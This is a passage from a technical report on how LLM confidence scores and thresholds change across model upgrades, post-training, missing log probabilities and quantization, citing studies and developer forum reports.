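- 20 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B
- 30 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B
- 32 for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B
- 39 for Qwen2.5-32B

If an operator kept the threshold of 10 when switching to Qwen2.5-32B, the system would request answers without explanations whenever entropy was rising and the total was between 10 and 39. With the model's own threshold, many of those requests would allow an explanation. But three models from two families share a threshold of 32, so a threshold sometimes remains valid after a change of model.

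Even when models' best thresholds differ widely, using one model's threshold for another can do little harm. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) measured how much a utility score fell after such swaps, using models that estimate whether a student has mastered a skill, not language models. In 26 moves from classical to neural models, the median loss was 0.008, but the mean was 0.060 and the largest was 0.221. Most of these moves did little damage but a few did a lot, so one harmless swap is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

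Similarity cut-offs tuned on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 failed on its successors, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, according to several operators. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which a search system compares to score how similar two texts are. In the forum thread *PG Vector Search Stopped Working On Newest Embedding Model*, a developer switched to the small model, re-indexed all stored data and got empty search results. Another replied that after the same migration, a cut-off of 0.8 had also returned nothing until they lowered it to almost half. The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* compared every pair of five words and found an average similarity of about 85% with the old model and 43% with the new ones. One user in *Anyone else testing the new V3 embedding models for QnA?* explained that the old model's scores fell only between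 0.7 and 1.0, so a cut-off in that range could exclude nearly everything once scores spread lower. A new cut-off may not fully fix the system. The operator of a tutoring chatbot, writing in *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, lowered the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.2 but found that three test queries also changed order. They scored 0.774, 0.782 and 0.790 with the old model, and 0.248, 0.196 and 0.217 with the new one. These are individual reports from people who noticed a problem, so they don't show how common it was. OpenAI's published list of upcoming shutdowns doesn't include the old embedding model, so operators can still put off this change, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on January 14, 2027.

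### Why nothing raises an alarm

In the invented cascade, every request still gets a well-formed answer after the confidence scores rise, and the cheap model still scores 80% on a benchmark. Costs fall and answers arrive sooner, so the fault looks like an improvement unless someone is watching the escalation rate, which has dropped from 30% to 10%. The newly accepted answers include 900 wrong ones, and no second model or person checks them. Each user sees too few answers to notice that the error rate has nearly doubled, from 8% to 15%.

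The opposite shift is easier to notice because more requests are escalated, so the bill rises, or a queue builds up if people handle them. But the operator may think the requests have become harder, especially since accuracy has gone up slightly.

A score can also disappear without an error. In January 2026, a developer who used log probabilities as a confidence signal for classification reported such a case in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. With structured output turned on, which forces the answer into a fixed format, GPT-4.1 returned the log probabilities the developer requested, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list. Without structured output, GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities normally.

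Whether a program receives scores also depends on how it requests them. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Calls that set only the number of alternative tokens succeeded but returned no log probabilities until the user added a second setting. Software between the application and the vendor can also drop the request for scores. LiteLLM, a common interface to many vendors' models, normally raises an error if a program sends an option that the chosen model doesn't support. But its *Drop Unsupported Params* page describes a setting that removes the option and sends the rest of the request. If that option was the request for log probabilities, the answer comes back without them.

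The effect of missing confidence scores depends on the application's code. If the code replaces them with a default of 1, every answer passes the threshold. In the invented cascade, nothing then escalates, so accuracy falls to the cheap model's 80% and the average cost falls to 1 unit. If the default is 0, everything escalates, which gives 90% accuracy at a cost of 11 units.

Code can also assign full confidence by accident when log probabilities are missing. If it sums the log probabilities and exponentiates the total, an empty list sums to 0, and exp(0) = 1. A programmer who replaces a missing log probability with 0, thinking 0 is the lowest possible score, also gives it a probability of 1. Code that averages the log probabilities would usually fail with a division-by-zero error on an empty list.

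A failed request is disruptive, but it reveals the problem. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that requests for log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models suddenly began to fail, without any announcement they could find, so they knew at once that their scores were gone. Sah and colleagues chose a cautious default for their retrieval trigger, which fetched documents if the confidence rating was missing or unreadable.

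## How do confidence scores change from one model version to the next?

A new model version has usually been trained differently from the old one, which can make its confidence scores better or worse. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and answer in ways people like. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training makes high-reward answers more likely. When the rewards come from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Post-training can push token probabilities toward 0 and 1.

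### Why post-training sharpens probabilities

Pretraining penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which. If the model gives A the probability p, its average penalty is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.7, so pretraining pushes the model toward a calibrated probability.

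Reinforcement learning pushes it elsewhere. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is largest at p = 1, so the model earns the most by always answering A, although A is right only 70% of the time.

Many training recipes limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model under this penalty gives each answer its original probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, A's average reward is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and A's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.99. For questions on which A is right 60% of the time, it rises from 0.60 to 0.92. A threshold of 0.9 would reject A on both types of question before this training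 and accept it on both afterward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, has the same optimum.

The scores keep their order in this example, so a threshold of 0.95 would again separate the two kinds of question. But a reward can also depend on things other than correctness. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. A reward model predicts human preferences and supplies the reward during training. This one gave plainly worded answers an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers with a phrase expressing certainty and −1.86 for answers with a phrase expressing doubt. Training on such rewards steers a model away from hedged wording, whether or not the doubt is justified. Raising the temperature to its maximum did not remove the tested models' preference for confident phrases over doubtful ones.

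In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about pretraining from single tokens to whole answers. They sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning and use the share of the largest group as the confidence score. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence in a set of answers, but only 60% of them are right. Giving those answers less probability would lower the model's pretraining penalty, and the theory assumes that pretraining finds such easy gains. To make this adjustment, the model must predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such gains are left, but they have only partial proofs for the other steps.

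### GPT-4 and earlier models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. The two performed equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so exam results would not have revealed the change.

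A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that temperature scaling could repair much of this kind of damage. Their RLHF model looked very miscalibrated at first, but dividing its logits by 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem. On a question with two options, this turns a score of 0.99 into 0.86 and a score of 0.90 into 0.71, and raising the threshold would work just as well. Kadavath and colleagues called the test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature scaling can't fix.

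A single temperature also can't correct the scores well if training has distorted some tokens more than others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict a separate temperature for each token. They reported that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Using different temperatures can also change which of two answers scores higher, which moving a threshold can't do.

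GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5, at least on medical questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, using the probability of the chosen option as the score. GPT-4's answers with scores of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, but GPT-3.5's answers with similar scores were right only 55% of the time. If an operator had tuned a threshold on GPT-4 and then switched to GPT-3.5 to save money, the error rate among answers with such scores would have risen from 7% to 45%. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because post-training can make GPT-4 worse calibrated than its base model but still leave it better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

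Fine-tuning doesn't always damage calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose. Calibration got worse on some datasets but improved on more. When accuracy rises as much as confidence, the gap between them doesn't grow.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

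Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from several families, using four datasets. They asked each base model and its post-trained counterpart to answer in a single word, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). The base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they used chain of thought. The post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

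Calibration also depended on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while one that had received only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated. This agrees with Moon's finding that overconfidence rose between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that average token entropy in one training sequence fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.776 after DPO, so most of the drop came from DPO.

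Chain of thought creates a separate problem for token probabilities, even if post-training has not sharpened them. Suppose a model writes an argument before each answer, and reaches answer A in 60% of its attempts and answer B in the other 40%. In either case, the answer token might have a probability of 0.99, because that number measures how well the answer fits the argument before it. The chance that another attempt would reach the same answer is still 60% for A and 40% for B.

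An operator who turns on reasoning can therefore see scores rise toward 1 without any change in the model's weights. Sampling the whole answer several times would reveal the split between A and B, but it multiplies the compute needed. It also fails if the model follows the same wrong argument every time.

### A moderation firm's lost signal

*Alignment is not free* (2025), a blog post by mlin4589, describes how Variance, a firm that uses language models to moderate content, lost its confidence signal after changing models. Variance asked GPT-4o whether a piece of content broke a rule. When the model answered "true", the firm used the probability of that token to spot false positives. After the firm switched to GPT-4.1-mini, the probability of "true" was close to 1 in every case. Variance tried three substitute signals, and none worked.

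The post attributes the loss to alignment, the post-training that makes models follow instructions and safety rules. In an online discussion, a reader objected that earlier OpenAI models had also gone through this training, and that the post mentions distillation as another possible cause. mlin4589 replied that the explanation was "more of a hunch" and hoped someone would try to reproduce the effect.

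In the same discussion, mlin4589 cited OpenAI's documentation on GPT-4 as evidence that post-training makes models much less calibrated. OpenAI did report this, but it compared GPT-4 with the GPT-4 base model. That comparison can't explain why GPT-4o kept a useful signal and GPT-4.1-mini didn't, since both are post-trained. The two models also differ in size and training data, and GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller model rather than GPT-4o's direct successor. The case is good evidence that a signal can disappear in an upgrade, but it comes from one firm and doesn't establish the cause.

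### Log probabilities that still rank answers

The same model's log probabilities worked well on some tasks at Indeed, a job-search company. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge text that another model had written about job seekers and vacancies. For each of seven checks, such as whether the claims matched a résumé, the judge wrote an analysis and gave a yes or no verdict. The probability of the "yes" or "no" token distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.602 and 0.995, measured on about 476 human-labelled examples per check.

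The log probabilities of GPT-4.1-mini were useless or misleading on three public benchmarks. The task in SummEval is to judge whether a summary agrees with a news article, and in FEVER and SciFact it is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Between 99% and 100% of the scores were above 0.999, much as at Variance. AUROC was close to chance on FEVER (0.523) and SciFact (0.511). On SummEval it was 0.371, which means that wrong verdicts tended to get slightly higher scores than correct ones.

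Part of the conflict with Variance's account may come from the two sides looking at the scores differently. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99 both look like 1 on a chart, but AUROC depends only on which score is higher. In Indeed's check of whether claims matched the source, the average scores of right and wrong verdicts differed by 0.044, yet AUROC was 0.716. Using such small differences requires unrounded scores and a threshold very close to 1.

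The task matters too, since the same model gave very different results on the public benchmarks and in Indeed's checks. Output format doesn't seem to explain the difference. Qi and colleagues link the near-1 scores to structured JSON output, but an example prompt from Indeed's checks also asks for JSON. They also report no comparison with GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether the upgrade at Variance was the cause.

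Some of the high AUROC values are based on very few errors. When checking whether a text contained any claims about the job seeker, GPT-4.1-mini was right 98.7% of the time, so it got only about six of 476 verdicts wrong. The AUROC of 0.912 depends on where those six ranked by confidence. The AUROC of 0.840 for whether the listed skills were relevant is more reliable, because the model got about 50 of those verdicts wrong.

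Newer open models did no better on the public benchmarks. Qi and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off. The log probabilities had an AUROC between 0.325 and 0.417 on SummEval and between 0.421 and 0.494 on FEVER. The largest model had the lowest AUROC on SummEval. With any of these models, raising the threshold on SummEval would tend to discard right verdicts before wrong ones.

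#### Signals from the written analysis

Qi and colleagues replaced the log probabilities with signals from the judge's written analysis, which needs no extra calls to the model. The signals include the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict, how evenly the claims split, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source document. The method also counts words such as "however" and "unclear". A simple statistical model, fitted to labelled examples, combines these measures into one score.

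The table compares AUROC for both kinds of score. The last two columns also show how the analysis-based score changed from one OpenAI model to a later one.

| Task | Log probability, GPT-4.1-mini | Analysis signals, GPT-4.1-mini | Analysis signals, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims present | 0.912 | 0.806 | 0.902 |
| Claims match source | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.726 |
| Job details correct | 0.706 | 0.915 | 0.879 |
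| Skills relevant | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.807 |
| Logically plausible | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
| Grammar | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| No overpromising | 0.602 | 0.459 | – |
| SummEval | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.755 |
| FEVER | 0.523 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| SciFact | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.798 |

Ranking quality fell on seven of the nine tasks with results for both models, even though Qi and colleagues refitted the statistical model each time. The clearest rise, on the first check, is weak evidence because GPT-5.4-mini made only about two errors there. The FEVER results are also noisy, with uncertainties of 0.07 and 0.11. The falls on the checks of claims, job details and skills are better supported, since GPT-5.4-mini made between 40 and 80 errors on each. The signals were still good enough to use on these three checks, where Indeed could catch 71% to 88% of the errors by sending 17% to 23% of the verdicts to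 a person.

A statistical model fitted to GPT-4.1-mini's analyses also worked on those of the three Qwen models, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69. Refitting it for Qwen gave about the same performance, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.70. This suggests the link between inconsistent reasoning and errors carries over between models, though AUROC doesn't measure whether the same threshold would. The inconsistency signals also miss errors in which the reasoning is consistent but wrong. On FEVER, in 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict.

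### When every sample gives the same answer

When log probabilities are missing or uninformative, developers often use agreement among repeated samples instead, but post-training can make this signal useless too. If a model gives the same answer every time, its agreement score is 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. In the conformal cascade by Dou, Lian and Li, 16 identical answers would leave one candidate in the prediction set, so the cascade would send the small model's answer straight to the user.

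Liu measured how often a model's sampled answers all agree on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that tend to attract common misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped similar ones. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. On those questions, agreement is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5), though it may still help on the other 60%.

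A comparison on the first 200 questions points to post-training as the cause. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten similar answers to 1% of the questions, and the post-trained version did so for 28.5%. In absolute terms, that is 2 questions against 57. The rates for other post-trained models were much lower:

- 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B
- 4.0% for Zephyr, a Mistral-based model trained with DPO
- 1.0% for Mistral-7B
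- 0.5% for Tulu-3, a Llama-based model trained with DPO and reinforcement learning

Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, because the share of questions affected rose from 1.5% (three questions) to 4.0% (eight) when Zephyr's training moved from supervised fine-tuning to DPO. Tulu-3 also went through DPO, but only one of its 200 questions was affected. The details of the training recipe seem to matter more than which method is used, so operators can't assume that agreement will keep working, or stop working, after an upgrade.

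The rates also depend on how one defines similar answers. Liu's main measure compares pairs of neighboring characters and groups two answers if at least 40% of the pairs found in either answer occur in both, so it compares spelling more than meaning. A second measure, based on embeddings, put all ten answers in one group for 79% of the 790 questions. With that kind of measure, the rate was 58% on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions.

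Answer length had an inconsistent effect. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the rate from 32% to 8%. But in a test with 200 questions and a limit of 200 tokens, the rate was 33.5%, compared with 0% for the base model. The difference between base and post-trained Qwen is therefore much better established than any particular rate.

Raising the temperature helped only a little. In a test with 50 questions and five samples each, all five answers agreed on 62% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 38% at 1.5. Drawing more samples at a fixed temperature also helped little. All the answers agreed on 46% of the questions with three samples and on 40% with ten.

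On the questions with uniform answers, where agreement gave no information, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, which is better than guessing but weak for a threshold. Across all of TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.622 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 0.537 for Qwen3-4B and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B. An operator who replaced Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-14B would have lost the little signal that token entropy provided.

Entropy predicted errors better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with an AUROC of up to 0.724. Qwen3-14B got 84.4% of all the problems right, and 93.2% of the half with the lowest entropy. Answer length was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.849, because the model tends to write more when a problem is hard for it. Accuracy on the half with the shortest answers was 96.0%. But length doesn't predict errors on factual questions, so a length threshold would work only for the kind of task it was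 tuned on.

### Which models return log probabilities

An upgrade can also remove log probabilities altogether. Burleigh reports that Anthropic's interface doesn't return them and that OpenAI's reasoning models hide them. Qi and colleagues report the same, citing the vendors' documentation as of March 2026, but Liu lists Anthropic among the vendors that provide them. Qi and colleagues add that GPT-5.4 returns log probabilities if the operator sets its reasoning effort to "none", and that several other vendors don't document support. Support can also end without notice, as it did for users of Gemini 2.5, so an operator needs to test the exact model and settings before switching.

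An operator who moves a system from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 has to choose between reasoning and the log probabilities the system uses as its confidence score. Turning reasoning off restores the log probabilities, but the answers may be less accurate, and the old threshold may not fit. With reasoning on, the operator needs another signal, such as agreement among samples or the consistency of the written analysis, and has to tune a new threshold for it. The operator has to choose before GPT-4.1 shuts down in January 2027.

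## What do quantization and distillation do to confidence scores?

An operator who runs an open model can keep the same version indefinitely, but quantizing it can still change its confidence scores. Developers usually publish a language model with 16 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits cuts the memory the model needs to about a half or a quarter, and often makes it faster. But it also makes the weights slightly inaccurate, which introduces small errors into the probabilities the model computes from them. Distillation goes further by replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it.

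### How rounding reaches the scores

The simplest way to quantize a model is round-to-nearest, which Khan and T (2026) use in *One Model, Two Precisions*. It cuts each row of weights into groups, often of 128, and places evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in the group. With b bits there are 2ᵇ levels, and the step between them is

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The quantizer stores each weight w as a whole number q, from which the model later rebuilds an approximate weight:

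q = round((w − min) / s)

rebuilt weight = s × q + min

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. At 4 bits there are 16 levels, so the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the minimum. The quantizer rounds this to 8, and the model rebuilds the weight as 0.10, an error of −0.02. At 8 bits the step is 0.75 / 255, or about 0.003, the stored number is 143 and the rebuilt weight is 0.1206.

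The error is at most half a step, which is 0.025 at 4 bits and 0.0015 at 8 bits. One unusually large weight widens the step for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit step would double to 0.10. Smaller groups limit this problem but take more storage, because each group needs its own step and minimum. If those two numbers take 16 bits each, a 4-bit weight takes an average of 4.25 bits in groups of 128 and 5 bits in groups of 32.

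Each layer of the model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. An error of −0.02 on a weight whose input is 3 changes the sum by −0.06. Errors with opposite signs partly cancel, and the rest passes to the next layer, which adds errors of its own. The sums in the last layer are the logits. The softmax probabilities change only if the errors shift the logits by different amounts.

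Several common methods are designed to keep these shifts small. GPTQ runs sample texts through the model and chooses rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ uses sample texts to find the weights that matter most and protects them. NF4, a 4-bit format in the bitsandbytes library, spaces its 16 levels unevenly to suit the usual spread of weights and needs no sample texts. FP8 stores numbers in an 8-bit floating-point format. Engineers call the sample texts "calibration data", but they need no labels and do not calibrate confidence.

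### Why a small lead is fragile

Whether rounding changes an answer depends on the model's lead, which is the score of its first choice minus the score of the runner-up, before softmax. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, which introduces a method called Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ). Let γ be the lead and Δ the shift that quantization causes in an option's score. The first choice and the runner-up swap places if

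Δ(runner-up) − Δ(first choice) > γ

The answer stays the same if every option's score moves by less than γ/2, because the first choice's score then falls by less than half its lead γ and any rival's rises by less than half. So if no score moves by more than η, the share of answers that change is at most the share with a lead of 2η or less.

Suppose quantization takes 0.4 off the lead of "yes" over "no" in two questions. In the first, "yes" has a probability of 0.95 and a lead of 2.94. The lead falls to 2.54 and the probability to 0.93. In the second, "yes" has a probability of 0.52 and a lead of 0.08. The lead falls to −0.32, so the model now answers "no" with a probability of 0.58, which is higher than the 0.52 it gave "yes" before.

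Quantization can push a score across a threshold even when the possible answers are far from tied. On a yes/no question, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a logit lead of 1.39. If quantization can move the lead by up to 0.4 in either direction, any score that was between 0.73 and 0.86 could cross a threshold of 0.8, even though the answer would stay the same.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented example in which quantization changes a model's probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05. For that to happen, the difference between the two logits would have to grow by 2.9, and the average changes they measured were much smaller.

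The precision of the logits also affects confidence scores, even when the weights aren't quantized. Felicio (2026) notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that logit values in bf16, a common 16-bit format, are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. On a yes/no question, a 0.125 step in one logit can move a score from 0.80 to 0.82. In a typical case in Felicio's tests, the top two tokens were exactly tied at about 1% of positions.

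*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) turns the margin condition into a test that an operator can run on the quantized model alone. To set up the test, the operator runs both versions on some unlabelled inputs and measures how much quantization changed the gaps between the score of the quantized model's first choice and the other scores. A high quantile of these changes becomes the minimum lead, and the system accepts the quantized model's first choice only if it leads the second choice by at least that much. If the operator uses the 95% quantile and new inputs resemble the old ones, at most about 5% of all inputs will pass the test even though quantization changed their first choice. The test checks only agreement with the original model, so a wrong answer that both versions give can still pass.

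### The first measurements

Two 2024 papers showed that much of what quantization does may not show up in accuracy. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to quantize models from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families to 4 bits, then tested them on six sets of commonsense questions.

On the HellaSwag set, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the average probability that LLaMA-7B gave to the true answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7%. It fell from 61.1% to 59.7% for Mistral-7B, and by 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points for the BLOOM and OPT models of similar size. All four drops were statistically significant.

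A system with a threshold has no access to the true answer, however, so it uses the probability of the answer the model chose. Quantization hardly changed this probability, which fell on average from 96.8% to 96.5% for LLaMA and changed by no more than 0.04 points for the other three models. The models were also about 95% confident in their wrong answers, both before and after quantization, so a threshold on this score would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

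Proskurina and colleagues found that quantization changed confidence most on questions where the original model's confidence was lowest, as expected from the softmax arithmetic. Calibration error mostly increased, rising by about 4 points from 37.8% for LLaMA on HellaSwag. But it fell by about 3 points for the smallest BLOOM and OPT models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

### Answers that flip while accuracy holds

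The other 2024 paper, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, counted flips, meaning answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused almost no flips. Also counting wrong answers that change to other wrong answers would raise the multiple-choice figures by another 20% to 40%.

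Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer instead of the right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the lead, the difference in probability between the model's top two answers. On MMLU, Llama-2 70B had an average lead of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers changed more easily. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

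Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Quantization makes 30 right answers wrong and changes 53 wrong ones. If 40% of those 53 become right, the model gains 21 right answers. Accuracy drops only from 60.0% to 59.1%, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Quantization flipped more answers on harder tasks. With 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, compared with 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physics. On GSM8K's math problems, where one changed step can alter the result, 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization flipped 12% to 30%. The number of bits does not reliably predict how many answers will change. One 8-bit method changed 1.6% of Yi-34B's right answers on MMLU, and another changed 36.4%.

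Khan and T found many changed answers in two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They counted every change, including those from one wrong option to another. The table compares each version with an 8-bit version of the same model. The 4-bit versions use groups of 32 weights and the others use groups of 128.

| Bits | Accuracy, 0.6B | Changed answers, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B | Changed answers, 1.7B |
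|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5% | – | 67.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 27.8% |

At 6 bits, both models kept their accuracy, but one changed about one answer in six and the other about one in ten. Even at 8 bits, the smaller model answered 5.0% of the questions differently from its 16-bit original. These rates are probably near the high end, because small models are more sensitive to quantization and Khan and T simulated plain rounding without the corrections that GPTQ makes.

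A threshold offers some protection against flips. On a yes/no question, a shift of 0.4 in log-odds can change the answer only if the old and new scores are both below 0.6. A cascade with a threshold of 0.8 escalates the question both before and after quantization, so users never see the flip. Small shifts do more harm to such a system by moving unchanged answers across the threshold. Flips still matter when an operator reuses old test results, because the record of which questions the model got right is no longer valid, even though the labelled questions and their true answers are.

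#### Estimating flips from published figures

Felicio compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted flips, the cases where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. She also measured the total variation distance between their next-token probabilities to see how closely flips follow it.

The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. For 95% of the copies, the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. If the reported average total variation is 0.04, an operator can therefore expect about 4% of the top tokens to change. In a later test on new models, one model's ratio fell to about 0.9 on code.

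Total variation distance also limits how far a token's probability can move, because it is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, including "the next token is X". If the distance is 0.03 at the answer's position, a score of 0.82 cannot drop below 0.79. An average distance across positions guarantees less, because the distance at some positions can be much larger. With an average of 0.02, at most a fifth of positions can have a distance of 0.10 or more, but those could include the answers that matter to the application.

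Most reports give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. For small shifts, flips grow with its square root, so four times the divergence means only about twice as many flips. The relationship also depends heavily on the model and text. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts, the one with the lower KL divergence had more flips in 11% of cases, while the one with the lower total variation had more flips in 1%.

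At positions with a small lead, compression reduced the lead about as often as it increased it. Its effect there is more like random noise than the uniform stretching caused by a temperature change. Noise can push answers across a threshold in both directions, so the system may escalate different requests while the escalation rate hardly changes. Changing the threshold can't restore the original set of escalated requests.

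#### Disagreement as a confidence score

Since rounding mostly changes doubtful answers, Khan and T tested whether disagreement between two precisions of the same model could reveal errors. An 8-bit version answered each question, and a 6-bit version then gave its own probability for that answer. For the 0.6B model, this second probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit version's answer, which needs no second pass. The two measures ranked answers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

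Adding random noise of the same size to the weights worked about as well as 4-bit rounding, which again suggests that quantization acts like noise. Asking the 8-bit version again with the answer options reordered was more useful and raised AUROC to 0.732. A 3-bit version was close to guessing and disagreed most with the 8-bit version's confident answers, which reversed one measure of disagreement and gave it an AUROC of 0.410.

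### How much confidence and calibration change

Yang and colleagues provide the widest comparison, with eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine datasets. They quantized each model to 4 bits in several ways. For four standard methods, ECE rose from the original model's level in 58% to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and dataset, and stayed the same or fell in the rest.

The average change in ECE was also small. For the three standard methods with published averages, it ranged from −0.009 to +0.015, depending on the method and group of datasets. Accuracy fell more consistently, in 76% to 85% of the combinations, so any change in confidence usually came with a drop in accuracy.

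Individual scores changed more than those averages suggest. The gap between the probabilities of the top two options changed by 0.14 to 0.19 on average, while average confidence changed by only 0.02 to 0.06, so many of the individual changes must have canceled out.

On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues also compared confidence in right and wrong answers:

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
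|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% | 13.5 points |
| GPTQ, with sample questions | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% | 12.5 points |
| NF4 | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 12.5 points |

GPTQ lowered confidence in both right and wrong answers, so an unchanged threshold would probably escalate more requests. NF4 barely changed the overall level of confidence. But with both methods, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed by about a point, and a new threshold cannot restore it. The loss is small, and part of it may come from the drop in accuracy, which changes the mix of answers in the right and wrong groups.

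Other studies found mild effects. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), average confidence was slightly lower at 4 bits in most cases, with larger drops for certain pairs of model and dataset. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with their FP8 and AWQ versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. For scores based on token probabilities, ECE and AUROC got slightly worse, typically by no more than 5%, with larger declines in smaller models. When the models stated their confidence as a number, quantization slightly improved the results of small models but worsened those of larger ones.

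These results suggest that confidence scores often keep most of their usefulness in good 8-bit and 4-bit versions, but the old threshold may no longer work. In Shire and Kim's tests of a safety filter, false alarms rose fifteenfold while AUROC barely changed. Tao and colleagues did not measure the effect on a fixed threshold.

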